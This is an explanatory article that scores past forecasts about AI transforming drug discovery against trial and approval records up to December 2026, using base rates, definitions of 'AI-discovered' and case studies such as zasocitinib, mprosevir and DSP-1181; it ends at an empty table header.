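# Forecasts that AI would transform drug discovery, and how they turned out

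## How a drug is developed and what makes it AI-discovered

Drug discovery is the search for a substance that could treat a disease. Drug development is the longer process of testing whether that substance is safe and works. Both are slow and expensive, and most attempts fail. Since about 2013, companies, investors, consultants and researchers have predicted that artificial intelligence would lead to more drugs, sooner, at lower cost and with fewer failures. They expected these gains to come mainly from machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules a person wrote.

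Whether these forecasts were right matters outside the drug industry too. Most forecasts about AI cannot be checked yet because they concern future events. The forecasts about drugs have had up to thirteen years to come true, and trial registries and regulators keep public records of what happened to the drugs. People who now promise that advanced AI will cure most diseases are talking about the same process, with the same laboratories, patients and regulators. The earlier forecasts are the closest thing to a track record for that promise, though it may turn out differently because AI is far stronger than it was in 2013.

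### From target to approval

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is a useful example because it has been through nearly the whole process. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the drug company Takeda now owns it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a list of drugs with some claim to the AI label, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide whether to approve it in the first quarter of 2027.

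A project starts with a target, which is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug should act on. Zasocitinib blocks a protein called TYK2, which was a known target before Nimbus began. Researchers choose a target because they think changing what it does will change the course of the disease. They can support this idea with published studies and tests in cells, but they only find out whether it is right much later, when they test the drug in patients.

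The search for a molecule comes next. *Unlocking the potential of AI in Drug Discovery* (2023), which Boston Consulting Group wrote for the British health charity Wellcome, divides this search into steps. Chemists first screen large collections of molecules for hits, meaning any that produce the desired response. They confirm that the hits have some basic good properties and shortlist the best as leads. Then they alter the leads repeatedly until one dissolves, is absorbed and behaves well enough to be a medicine. Each alteration requires designing, making and testing a compound, and these cycles take up much of the time. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds by computer while developing zasocitinib.

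The molecule that remains is the drug candidate. Preclinical studies test it in animals for harm and signs of effect. The company then files an Investigational New Drug application, the request to begin testing in people. Wellcome estimated the chance of getting from the start of discovery to human trials at around 35%.

Human trials come in three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety and dose in a few dozen people. Phase II tests for the first signs of benefit in patients. Phase III has to confirm the benefit in large groups, against a placebo or an existing treatment. In zasocitinib's two main Phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. With results like these, the company applies for approval and the regulator reviews the evidence.

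The trial sizes, times and costs in the table below are US averages from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024). That paper mostly used contracts for clinical trials between 2000 and 2018, while most earlier studies relied on companies' self-reported totals. The shares in the last column come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) and cover 2014 to 2023. Stages overlap, so the months run from the start of one stage to the start of the next.

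| Stage | Main purpose | People per trial | Months to next stage | Cost per drug (2018 dollars) | Share that advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Safety and effect in the laboratory and in animals | – | 31 | $11.8m | – |
| Phase I | Safety and dose | 51 | 17 | $7.1m | 47.3% |
| Phase II | First signs of benefit | 235 | 27 | $21.0m | 28.0% |
| Phase III | Confirmed benefit | 630 | 26 | $89.3m | 55.0% |
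| FDA review | Judging the evidence | – | 16 | $2.6m | 91.8% |

The months add up to just under ten years, about seven of them after the first human trial begins. Wellcome puts the whole process, including the search for a target, at 12 to 15 years. Even if a machine found perfect candidates overnight, the wait would still be seven years or more unless trials got shorter. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), from the research arm of a company that runs clinical trials, found that trials took longer in 2025 and that the gaps between them grew by three months. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, adds that total development time is back to its longest in a decade.

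"The cost of a drug" can refer to three quite different figures. Sertkaya and colleagues estimated that a company spends $172.7 million on one successful drug, including studies that continue after approval. To include spending on drugs that fail, they divided the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug at that stage reaches the market. Preclinical work, for example, costs $11.8 million per drug, and 8.5% of drugs at that stage reach the market, so companies spend about $139 million on preclinical work for each approved drug. Doing this for every stage brings the total to $515.8 million. Adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime, at 11% a year, brings it to $879.3 million.

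The preclinical share of the cost rises from 7% to 27% to 40% across those three totals, because preclinical spending covers the most failures and comes longest before any return. This share is also the least certain number in the table, since the researchers derived it from a ratio in an older study. Other estimates of the cost of a drug range from $314 million to $4.46 billion, and Wellcome used about $2.5 billion. A promise to "halve the cost of a drug" is therefore hard to interpret unless the cost is defined.

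### The odds of approval

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. For a drug entering Phase I, the base rate of approval is the product of the four shares in the table, because the drug has to clear every hurdle in turn:

0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067

Of 1,000 drugs that enter Phase I, 473 go on to Phase II, 132 to Phase III and 73 to regulatory review. Regulators approve 67 of them, or 6.7% of the drugs that entered Phase I.

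The multiplication also shows that better drugs would help most in Phase II. If every drug passed Phase II and nothing else changed, the overall success rate would rise from 6.7% to 24%. A perfect Phase I would raise it to 14%, a perfect Phase III to 12%, and a perfect record at review to only 7%. Phase II is where a company usually learns whether it chose a good target.

In these figures, Chancellor counted a programme as successful at a phase if it moved on to the next one. If a company drops a safe and promising drug because a rival reached the market first, that counts as a failure, and Chancellor names poor market prospects as a leading reason for dropping drugs. Each programme is a drug paired with a disease, so one molecule tested against three cancers counts as three of the 10,954 programmes.

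The rate has been falling. Earlier editions of the same series, which draws on a commercial database called Biomedtracker, gave 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% for 2011–20. Most of the fall was in Phase I, where more than 75% of programmes moved on in 2006–08 and fewer than 40% did in 2021–23. Chancellor's explanation is that Phase I used to be a safety check in healthy volunteers, whereas companies now often enrol patients, look for early hints of benefit and stop sooner if they see none. Some of the decline may therefore reflect good management. But it also makes Phase I an unreliable way to judge AI-discovered drugs, because a pass that looks impressive against the 2021–23 figure would look ordinary against the one for 2006–08.

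The mix of diseases also affects success rates. Chancellor's overall rate is 19.1% for blood disorders and 4.7% for cancer, so a company that works mainly on blood disorders should beat the average even without AI.

Other estimates of the success rate are higher than 6.7%. Wellcome gave a range of 9% to 14%, and the success rates that Sertkaya and colleagues took from published studies multiply to 12.5%. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, warned that earlier estimates used fairly small samples from industry-curated databases, which risked selection bias. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, collected published failure rates going back to 1963 and found that they had stayed between 80% and 91% for drugs entering Phase I. They attributed 77% of failures to biology, meaning that the drug was unsafe, did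 not work or did not behave in the body as hoped. Several of the researchers belong to groups that campaign against animal experiments, and they present this figure as a case for replacing animal tests. But they counted failures with no stated reason as non-biological, which if anything lowers the 77%.

A sensible starting estimate is that between 7% and 14% of drugs entering human trials will reach patients. Forecasting a much higher rate for AI-discovered drugs means expecting them to do better than the industry as a whole has done in sixty years.

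### Where AI comes in

AI can be used at almost any of these steps. At the start, software can search genetic and protein data, or thousands of microscope images of cells, for a protein that seems to drive a disease. It can also match an existing drug to a new disease, which is called repurposing. When chemists look for a molecule, a model can rank millions of known ones by how well they are likely to bind to a target, or generate molecules that nobody has made. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, helps chemists work on targets whose structure no laboratory has measured. Other models predict whether a molecule will be toxic. Later, AI can help choose patients for a trial or plan the trial itself.

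Wellcome found that more than 80% of publications on AI in drug discovery between 2018 and 2022 dealt with understanding disease, finding targets or improving small molecules (the kind of compound found in pills). Work on predicting toxicity lagged, partly because developers had little public data to train models on.

Roland sorted small drug companies' AI programmes that had reached human trials by how they had used AI. In the largest group, AI had designed a molecule, typically against a target that biologists already knew. In a smaller group, it had helped to find the target. In a handful it had done both, and in a few others it had chosen the disease or the patients. These uses don't quite match where drugs tend to fail, because designing a better molecule for a familiar target improves the chemistry but doesn't change the odds that acting on that target will treat the disease.

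### Three meanings of "AI-discovered"

No regulator or scientific body has set a standard for calling a drug "AI-discovered", and companies have reasons to use the term loosely. A firm that raised money as an AI-native biotech, meaning a drug company founded around AI as its main method of discovery, would like to credit its first success to AI. Most uses of the term fit one of three definitions.

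Under the strict definition, a drug is AI-discovered if both its target and its molecule came largely from machine learning. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a pill for a lung-scarring disease, meets this definition. According to the published account of its Phase II trial, generative AI produced both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule that blocks it. Roland's handful of combined programmes also meet the definition. The FDA has not approved any drug that meets it.

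The middle definition requires AI to have found only one of the two, either a new molecule for a known target or a new target for which chemists then found a molecule by ordinary means. Most of the drugs that companies advertise as AI-discovered meet no stricter definition than this, and it can be unclear whether a drug meets even this one. For example, Generate Biomedicines says that it used AI to optimise GB-0895, its antibody for severe asthma, so that the antibody binds more tightly and lasts longer in the body. Whether that counts as discovering the antibody or only improving it depends on how much of the final molecule came from the software, which outsiders can rarely check.

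The loose definition includes any drug for which AI made a real contribution at some step, including a new use for an old drug. The usual example is baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug that the London company BenevolentAI proposed as a treatment for COVID-19. The FDA later gave it full approval for that use. By this definition, an AI discovery reached patients years ago, although no new molecule discovered by AI has done so.

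Zasocitinib is a borderline case between the loose and middle definitions. Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, which calculates how a molecule should bind from the forces between atoms. Chemists used such simulations long before the current wave of AI. The drug's target was not new. Peter Tummino, Nimbus's head of research, said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". If the FDA approves zasocitinib in early 2027, journalists will probably use the term anyway.

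### What makes a prediction scorable

A prediction that others can score has four parts: an event, a date, a probability, and resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the event happened. Many statements about AI and drugs lack most of these. In Wellcome's survey, 84% of people who used AI in drug discovery, and 70% of those who did not, expected it to have a significant impact on the field within five years. This prediction has a date but no event, because nobody defined "significant impact", so in 2028 enthusiasts and sceptics will both be able to claim they were right.

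Two invented predictions show the difference. The first is vague:

> AI is about to transform the search for new medicines, and patients will soon feel the benefit.

No possible outcome would prove this wrong. "About to" and "soon" have no end, and one repurposed drug could pass for a transformation. The second is precise:

> By 31 December 2031, the FDA will approve a new drug whose target and molecule both came largely from machine learning. Probability: 30%.

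The resolution criteria for a forecasting question might say that the drug must contain an active ingredient the FDA has never approved before, that a peer-reviewed paper published before the approval must describe how machine learning produced both the target and the molecule, and that approvals in other countries do not count. Each rule settles in advance a dispute that would otherwise arise when the question is resolved.

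The probability makes it possible to grade the forecaster as well as the forecast. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 30% forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if an approval comes in time and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if none does. A person who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster who averages more than 0.25 over many questions would have done better by answering 50% to all of them. A single score is weak evidence of skill, since a 30% event should happen three times in ten. A prediction with an event and a date but no probability can still turn out true or false, but the forecaster gets no credit for being rightly unsure.

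Base rates help to judge a forecast like 30% before its date arrives. A drug that has reached Phase III has about an even chance of approval (0.550 × 0.918 = 0.505). Rentosertib began Phase III in September 2026, and the trial's registry entry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for main results. An average FDA review of 16 months would put a decision in early 2031 at the earliest, even with no time allowed for preparing the application. The trial is running only in China, so the FDA may well want further evidence. For this one drug, 30% by the end of 2031 looks high, and a forecaster who gave that figure would have to be counting on other candidates as well.

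## How many AI-discovered drugs were promised, and how many arrived

Most people who predicted a wave of AI-discovered drugs never said how many there would be or when they would come. A few did, and most of their deadlines have passed. None of them gave a probability, so their forecasts can't be compared using Brier scores.

### One hundred drugs in ten years

The highest forecast came from Chris Gibson, co-founder of the Salt Lake City company Recursion, which he ran until January 2026. Fortune reported in 2025 that in the company's early days Gibson "frequently predicted" it would develop 100 drugs in 10 years. Recursion's robots add compounds to human cells and photograph the results, and its software looks for compounds that make diseased cells resemble healthy ones.

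Gibson's prediction left open when the ten years began and what counted as developing a drug. If they began when Recursion was founded, which the company dates to 5 November 2013, the deadline would be November 2023. To "develop" a drug could mean getting it approved, getting it into human trials or just working on it. Levine, who interviewed Gibson for a podcast on rare diseases, described a narrower goal of 100 drugs for rare diseases, which Recursion would reach by finding new uses for compounds that other companies had abandoned. That was less far-fetched than inventing 100 molecules, because somebody had already made these compounds and begun testing them in people.

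Recursion missed the target, however it is interpreted. In early 2025, more than a year after the deadline, it had no approved drugs, eight in human trials and twenty-odd programmes in total, including those still in the laboratory. Some of those programmes may have started at Exscientia, a British rival with which it had merged.

Long before that, it was already too late to reach 100 approvals. Recursion got permission for its first human trial in July 2018. A drug in the US takes an average of 86 months to go from the start of Phase I to approval, so at that pace even the first drug would have been approved in September 2025. A company can sometimes skip Phase I if others have already tested the compound for safety, but that would have brought the date forward only to April 2024.

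The target of 100 drugs was as unrealistic as the deadline. Reaching it in ten years would have meant an average of ten approvals a year for one start-up, when the FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year from the whole industry. Gibson told Fortune that Recursion would be twice as good as the industry average if 80% of its drugs failed in trials. At that success rate, 100 approvals would require 500 drugs in trials, and at the industry's recent rate of 6.7%, about 1,500. By January 2024, two months after the deadline, the world's AI-native biotechs had together put at least 75 drugs and vaccines into trials, according to a Boston Consulting Group count that Fortune cites.

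### From 30% of new drugs to a single candidate

The technology research firm Gartner made the forecast with the highest percentage. In March 2023, its analyst Burke (2023) expected "more than 30% of new drugs and materials to be systematically discovered" with generative AI by 2025, "up from zero today" (*Beyond ChatGPT*). Burke repeated the figure in IT World Canada's *4 Generative AI Use Cases That Will Add Value to Enterprises*.

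If "new drugs" means newly approved drugs, as it usually does, the forecast was already hopeless when Burke made it. At the average pace, a drug that entered preclinical studies in March 2023 would win approval in December 2032. Nearly all the drugs that regulators would approve by the end of 2025 were already in human trials, and generative AI had discovered none of them, by Burke's account.

"New drugs" could also mean new candidates, which would give generative AI a better chance. No public register records how companies find their candidates, but the 75 drugs and vaccines from AI-native biotechs would be about 0.7% of the 10,954 drug programmes that Chancellor's study of success rates covered between 2014 and 2023. This comparison is rough, because Chancellor counted a drug once for each disease, large drug companies use AI too, and the period ends two years before Gartner's deadline.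 Still, the share would have had to grow more than fortyfold to reach 30%.

The forecast could be right only if "discovered using generative AI" covers any project in which a chemist consulted a generative model at some point. Nobody knows how many projects that would include. Burke also combined drugs and materials in one percentage, which can't be checked because there is no count of new materials.

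Around the middle of 2024, another Gartner analyst, Harwood, predicted in *Fast tracking drug discovery in Australia with GenAI* that at least one drug candidate discovered by generative AI would reach Phase III by 2025. This was far more modest than the earlier forecast for the same year, which Harwood did not mention. The two are hard to reconcile, because one candidate in Phase III would hardly have been worth predicting if generative AI was about to account for almost a third of new drugs.

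Harwood's forecast came close, missing by weeks or by about nine months, depending on whether an antibody that AI optimised counts as one that AI discovered. The first patient in the Phase III trial of GB-0895, Generate Biomedicines' AI-optimised asthma antibody, received a dose in January 2026. The first patient in rentosertib's Phase III trial received one in September 2026. The date on which a drug reached Phase III is also debatable, because Harwood did not define "reach" and a company may announce and register a trial well before it treats anyone.

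Harwood also forecast that in 2026 discovery would reach an "inflection point" at which strategies that start on a computer overtake traditional laboratory research at major drug companies. The year is almost over, and there is no agreed way to tell whether this has happened. Comparisons of budgets, numbers of projects and numbers of candidates might give different answers.

### The position in December 2026

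The FDA has not approved any new drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's list, last checked on 18 November. In September, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) reported in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* had called AI's effect in the clinic "disappointingly limited". They added that very few of the AI medicines had got beyond Phase II.

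This is a poor result compared with the forecasts, but it is weak evidence about how good the drugs are. A drug developed at the average pace had to enter Phase I by October 2019 to win approval by December 2026, and few AI-discovered drugs had done so. If the 75 drugs and vaccines in Boston Consulting Group's count succeed at the usual rate of 7% to 14%, regulators will eventually approve between five and ten of them, with most approvals coming around 2030. Multiplying the base rates in 2023 would have predicted roughly the present result.

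Six drugs matter most for judging the forecasts because they are in the last stages of testing or already on sale. The two not yet mentioned are mprosevir, a Chinese pill for COVID-19, and intismeran, a cancer treatment that Merck and Moderna make separately for each patient.

| Drug | What AI did | Position in December 2026 | Definition it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Found the target and the molecule | Phase III in China | Strict |
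| GB-0895 | Optimised the antibody | Phase III | Middle, if optimising counts as discovering |
| Zasocitinib | Helped to assess compounds, alongside physics-based simulation | FDA review | Loose; middle if the simulation counts as AI |
| Mprosevir | Helped to pick compounds from a laboratory screen | Conditional approval in China | Loose |
| Intismeran | Chooses the tumour targets for each patient | Phase III, main goals met | Loose; middle if those targets count |
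| Baricitinib | Suggested a new use | FDA approval for COVID-19 | Loose |

### Zasocitinib

The FDA has given zasocitinib Priority Review, a faster track, and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Europe's regulator is also reviewing it. About 92% of drugs that reach FDA review win approval, and zasocitinib has strong results.

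Takeda tested zasocitinib in two main Phase III trials with 693 and 1,108 participants, BioPharma Dive reported. All participants had moderate-to-severe plaque psoriasis, which causes raised, scaly patches. Each received zasocitinib, a placebo or an older pill, Otezla. Doctors scored the patches by area and severity on a standard index. After 16 weeks the score had fallen by at least 90% in more than half of the patients on zasocitinib, according to AJMC (2025), and about 30% had completely clear skin. Both shares were still rising at week 24.

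A third trial gives better evidence of how much the molecule's design contributed. It compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, a pill from Bristol Myers Squibb that blocks the same protein, TYK2. At week 16, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 13.9% on deucravacitinib. The choice of target cannot explain this gap, since both drugs act on TYK2. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, the trial's principal investigator, Stein Gold (2026), attributed the gap to zasocitinib affecting TYK2 more selectively and blocking an inflammatory signal called IL-23 for longer.

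So computer-aided design can produce a much better drug for a target that biologists already understand. Nimbus and its partner, the software company Schrödinger, used machine learning alongside physics-based simulation. AI's share of the improvement is unknown because nobody has published results from the same project without machine learning.

Nimbus's head of research declined to call zasocitinib the first AI drug, but the trade press has been less cautious. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, an interview with the Takeda executive in charge of the drug, presents its design as AI-driven. World Pharma Today went further with the headline *ai crafted pill succeeds trials of plaque psoriasis patients*.

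Nimbus has the stronger case. Zasocitinib clearly meets the loose definition, but it meets the middle one only if machine learning did most of the discovery work or if physics simulation counts as AI.

### Mprosevir

China's drug regulator has approved mprosevir, a drug that its developers credit partly to AI. It treats mild and moderate COVID-19 in adults. Westlake University in Hangzhou made the approval public on 2 September 2026. According to People's Daily's *China aprueba la comercialización del primer fármaco innovador asistido por IA* (2026), mprosevir belongs to China's highest category of new medicines, which is for drugs never sold before in any country. The approval is conditional, which generally means that the company may sell the drug while it gathers further evidence.

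The Mprosevir project began in March 2020. It targeted 3CLpro, a protein the coronavirus needs to copy itself. By the end of 2025, more than 100 projects worldwide were targeting the same protein. AI therefore did not find the target, and the case for calling Mprosevir AI-discovered depends on AI's role in finding the molecule.

To find one, the researchers used a DNA-encoded library, a method that 潮新闻's *西湖大学自主研发，国内首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (2026) compares to fishing. Chemists mix a huge number of compounds, each carrying its own DNA barcode. They drop the target protein into the mixture, pull it out and read the barcodes of the compounds stuck to it. Many compounds stick in the wrong place or stick to almost anything, and making each one to check it takes a lot of work. Two scientists proposed such libraries in 1992, but no drug found with one had won approval before Mprosevir.

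The screen reduced the Westlake library's 49 billion compounds to just over 100. An AI model trained for this target then chose nine of those to make and test. Six strongly blocked the protein, and one of them, WLU6937, became the drug. 刘 (2026) reported in *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* that AI models had also helped to set up the screen.

The laboratory screen narrowed the field by a factor of almost 500 million, and the AI model narrowed it by a further factor of about eleven. Six out of nine is a good success rate, but the team did not report testing the compounds the model excluded. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the model's selections were better than an experienced chemist's would have been.

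A 2023 paper, *Development of Highly Potent Noncovalent Inhibitors of SARS-CoV-2 3CLpro*, probably concerns the same project, since its researchers screened more than 49 billion compounds against the same protein. They ranked their hits with docking calculations, which estimate how well a molecule fits into a protein and are much older than the current wave of AI. The paper mentions making five compounds, while the later accounts mention nine, so it may cover a different part of the work.

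After choosing WLU6937, the team spent two years trying to improve on it, with AI models guiding each round of experiments. This work did not produce a better drug, and the team concluded that the original molecule was the best. 潮新闻 treats this as proof that the first choice was exactly right.

Mprosevir therefore fits the loose definition. It would meet the middle one only if choosing nine compounds from a shortlist of 100 counted as largely discovering the molecule. Huang Jing, one of the Westlake professors behind the drug, claimed less for AI than the headlines did. Huang told 刘 that AI had played a substantial part in several key steps and already cuts research costs, but has not yet transformed drug development as a whole. Companies often use AI for just one step of early research, Huang said. This account is hard to reconcile with Harwood's forecast that computer-first strategies would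 overtake the laboratory by 2026.

### Baricitinib and intismeran

In February 2020, BenevolentAI's researchers proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, after searching a large database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases for existing medicines that might help. They thought it might hinder the virus from entering cells and calm the inflammation that makes severe cases dangerous. Large trials later found that it reduced deaths among hospitalized patients, and the FDA fully approved it for them in May 2022.

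BenevolentAI's prediction about baricitinib was specific, published before the trials, and correct. Few claims for AI in medicine have such a clear record. But doctors were already trying other arthritis drugs against the same inflammation, so somebody would probably have tested baricitinib soon even without the software. AI may have saved time, which mattered in a pandemic, but the drug already existed.

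Intismeran is harder to classify. A laboratory reads the genes of a patient's tumour, and an algorithm selects up to 34 mutations that the immune system is likely to recognise. Moderna then makes a strand of messenger RNA, which carries instructions for building proteins, to train the patient's immune system against those mutations. Patients receive it with Merck's established cancer drug Keytruda. The two companies have announced that their Phase III trial in melanoma met its goals for keeping patients free of recurrence and of distant spread.

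This drug depends on software more than any other in the table, in that an algorithm helps design a new molecule for every patient. But scientists devised the treatment itself, and the algorithm fills in the part that varies. Primack and Rychlewski consider this to be decision-making for individual patients rather than wholesale drug development. None of the forecasters seem to have had it in mind when they spoke of AI discovering drugs. They meant finding one molecule that would treat many people.

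### The scores

The table uses the latest reasonable date for each deadline and takes each forecast as its author worded it. The last row is a forecast by a lead investigator on the rentosertib trial, who expects approval three to four years after Phase III starts if all goes well.

| Forecast | Deadline | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson: Recursion develops 100 drugs in 10 years | November 2023, counting from its founding | False | False | False |
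| Burke: generative AI finds over 30% of new drugs and materials | End of 2025 | False | False | False for approved drugs; no data for candidates |
| Harwood: one generative-AI candidate in Phase III | End of 2025 | False, by about nine months | False, by weeks | False as worded; true if any kind of AI counts |
| Harwood: computer-first strategies overtake laboratory research | End of 2026 | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
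| Rentosertib investigator: approval within three to four years | September 2030 | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due |

Only one verdict depends on the definition. Harwood's first forecast would have been true if it had said "AI" instead of "generative AI", because zasocitinib and intismeran were in Phase III before the end of 2025. But both drugs were already in Phase III when Harwood wrote, so the forecast would have predicted something that had already happened.

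The three failed forecasts missed by very different margins. Gibson's and Burke's were so far off that they fail however their terms are defined, and a simple calculation using average trial times would have exposed the problem in advance. Harwood's missed by less. It predicted that a drug would start a trial within about 18 months, at a time when the likely candidates were already in earlier trials.

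Journalists more often ask whether any AI-discovered drug has been approved yet, and the definition matters much more for that question. Under the loose definition, the answer has been yes since 2022, because of baricitinib. Under the middle definition, it is no, unless one classifies Mprosevir generously and counts its Chinese approval. An FDA approval of zasocitinib in March would give supporters of the middle definition a better case, though still a disputed one. Under the strict definition, the answer is no and will remain so for at least three years.

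That is because only rentosertib meets the strict definition, and the investigator's range of three to four years runs from September 2029, a month before the trial's main results are due, to September 2030. Only the later date is realistic, and even that would leave eleven months to analyse the results, prepare an application and get it approved by China's regulator.

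## Predictions of faster discovery

A narrower forecast, that AI would shorten the time from target to drug candidate, has done much better than forecasts about approved drugs, which have mostly failed. Finding a candidate comes before human trials, so companies could report results within a year or two.

Exscientia, the British company that later merged with Recursion, made an early numerical forecast. Tanaka (2018), in *Re-energising Small Molecule Drug Discovery*, a presentation for the company in Tokyo, gave the typical path from idea to candidate as five years and 2,500 compounds. Exscientia's goal was 18 months and 500 compounds. In April 2021, the company announced that seven of its drugs had gone from project start to candidate in an average of 12 months, six months less than its goal.

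That count is hard to check because no regulator records when a discovery project begins or when a company settles on a candidate. Companies choose both dates themselves, as well as the figure for conventional discovery that they compare themselves with.

### DSP-1181

In January 2020, Exscientia and the Japanese company Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma announced that DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, had entered Phase I trials in Japan. It is widely described as the first AI-designed drug to be tested in humans. According to the announcement, in the University of Dundee's *Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma and Exscientia Joint Development New Drug Candidate* (2020), the "exploratory research phase" took less than 12 months, compared with an average of 4.5 years.

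In each cycle, Exscientia's software proposed new compounds and predicted how strongly each would act on the target, whether it would also act on other proteins, and how the body would handle it. Chemists then made and tested a small batch, chosen partly for what the model could learn from the results, and the company updated the model before the next cycle. People set the strategy and judged progress. AI helped to find the molecule but not the target, a serotonin receptor called 5-HT1A that biologists already knew well. Sumitomo had long experience with that family of receptors.

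The announcement did not say when the 12 months began or ended. The University of Dundee gave some dates in *Exscientia Ltd, a rapidly-growing market leader in Artificial Intelligence (AI)-driven drug discovery*, a case study it submitted to a national research assessment. Exscientia signed its agreement with Sumitomo in 2014 and delivered a molecule that met Sumitomo's criteria a year later. If that molecule was DSP-1181, the first human trial began more than four years after the fast stage ended. But it may have been a different molecule. Tanaka described the 12-month Sumitomo project as a search for a molecule that acts on two targets, while the announcement of DSP-1181 names only one target.

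The 12-month figure is less well supported than its repetition by several institutions suggests, because their accounts rely largely on the company. One of these accounts is UKRI's *Exscientia*, from Britain's public research funder. Part of UKRI had funded the research that led to Exscientia, whose founder, Andrew Hopkins, was a professor at Dundee. The best support comes from Sumitomo, which announced the drug jointly with Exscientia and must have known when the project started, though their press release also served to promote the drug.

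CAS, the division of the American Chemical Society that catalogues chemical substances, checked the chemistry using the patents, because the companies had not disclosed the exact structure of DSP-1181. CAS's *AI drug discovery* reports that 350 molecules were made during the project, a figure from Exscientia's prospectus for investors. The three molecules claimed in one patent all had the same arrangement of rings as haloperidol, an antipsychotic that the FDA approved in 1967. CAS concluded that chemists would "more than likely" have identified these molecules by traditional methods.

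CAS did not estimate how long that would have taken. But if DSP-1181 was close to familiar chemistry, the 4.5-year average is probably too long a baseline, since it includes projects that started with much less prior knowledge.

Sumitomo had stopped developing DSP-1181 by 2022, and the drug never reached Phase II, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a 2025 review.

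### DDR1 inhibitors in 21 days

Insilico made a more dramatic claim in September 2019, when its founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, and colleagues reported in *Deep learning enables rapid identification of potent DDR1 kinase inhibitors* that they had taken 21 days to discover molecules that block DDR1, a protein involved in scarring. WuXi AppTec, a large Chinese contract research company, had chosen the target and challenged Insilico to design molecules for it in record time, so Insilico could not pick an easy target. But the test was not fully independent, because WuXi made the molecules and several of its staff co-authored the paper.

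The model, called GENTRL, first learned to represent molecules as points in a 50-dimensional mathematical space and to turn points in that space back into molecules. It then searched the space for molecules with a high reward. The reward was higher for molecules that looked novel compared with patented compounds, resembled drugs that block kinases (the family of proteins DDR1 belongs to), and resembled known DDR1 blockers in particular.

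GENTRL produced 30,000 structures. Automatic filters and a partly random selection reduced these to 40, and by day 23 the team had picked the six that looked practical to make. WuXi's chemists had made all six by day 35, and the first laboratory tests were finished by day 46. Two of the six blocked the DDR1 protein strongly, two did so more weakly and two were inactive. The 21 days in the abstract cover only the work on the computer, so 46 days is a fairer figure because it includes making and testing the molecules.

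The team tested one of the strong molecules in mice to measure how long it stayed in the body, not whether it treated a disease. They acknowledged that their compounds might need further improvement. None of the six was a drug candidate, so neither 21 nor 46 days can be compared with the years a conventional team takes to reach one. The paper opens with an even less suitable comparison, a typical drug discovery timeline of 10 to 20 years.

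Other chemists objected that the best molecule was not very new. In *Dissecting the Hype With Cheminformatics*, Pat Walters used software to compare the molecule tested in mice with 3,147 existing drugs. The closest match was ponatinib, a leukaemia drug that blocks DDR1 about as strongly as Insilico's molecule does. A 2013 study had examined ponatinib's close relatives and their effect on DDR1. Walters therefore found the molecule's performance "not particularly surprising".

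Walters and Murcko (2020) discussed the DDR1 work in *Assessing the impact of generative AI on medicinal chemistry*, published in the same journal as the original work. Both had ties to Relay Therapeutics, another company that designs drugs by computer. Insilico's scientists defended the work in *After the Paper*, arguing that the molecule was new enough to patent and that a team with a small budget will choose the molecules that are cheapest to make.

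The resemblance is unsurprising, since Insilico trained GENTRL partly on known DDR1 blockers and rewarded it for producing similar molecules. A chemist who started from ponatinib might therefore have been just as quick, though this doesn't make the 46-day figure wrong. Insilico later accepted that a single generative model could not yet produce new molecules fit for human trials, and built Chemistry42, a platform that combines many models.

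### Averages across many programmes

Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates* gives the company's figures for 2021 to 2024, which are better evidence than one demonstration because they average over many projects. Insilico took about 13 months on average to choose a candidate and made about 70 molecules per programme. Its fastest programme, a cancer project with the Chinese company Fosun Pharma, took nine months.

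The Fosun project also shows how much a reported timeline depends on its starting date. In *After the Paper*, Insilico's scientists wrote that Fosun had nominated a candidate less than 40 days after the two companies became partners. This and the longer figure could both be right if Insilico had done most of the work before Fosun joined. But a reader who saw only the 40-day figure would think the project was almost seven times as fast.

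The figures for the programmes that Recursion inherited from Exscientia are similar. According to Exscientia's *Pipeline*, the company designed a drug candidate for inflammatory diseases within 11 months, and the chosen molecule was the 150th that chemists had made. Several large drug companies had tried and failed to find a suitable molecule for its target, PKC-theta. Bristol Myers Squibb licensed the drug, which suggests that an experienced buyer thought well of the molecule but doesn't confirm how long the design took. Exscientia reported testing 136 compounds for a cancer drug aimed at the protein CDK7, but didn't say how long that took.

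| Project | When the clock ran | Time | Molecules made | Was the target known? | Conventional figure offered | Who checked the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
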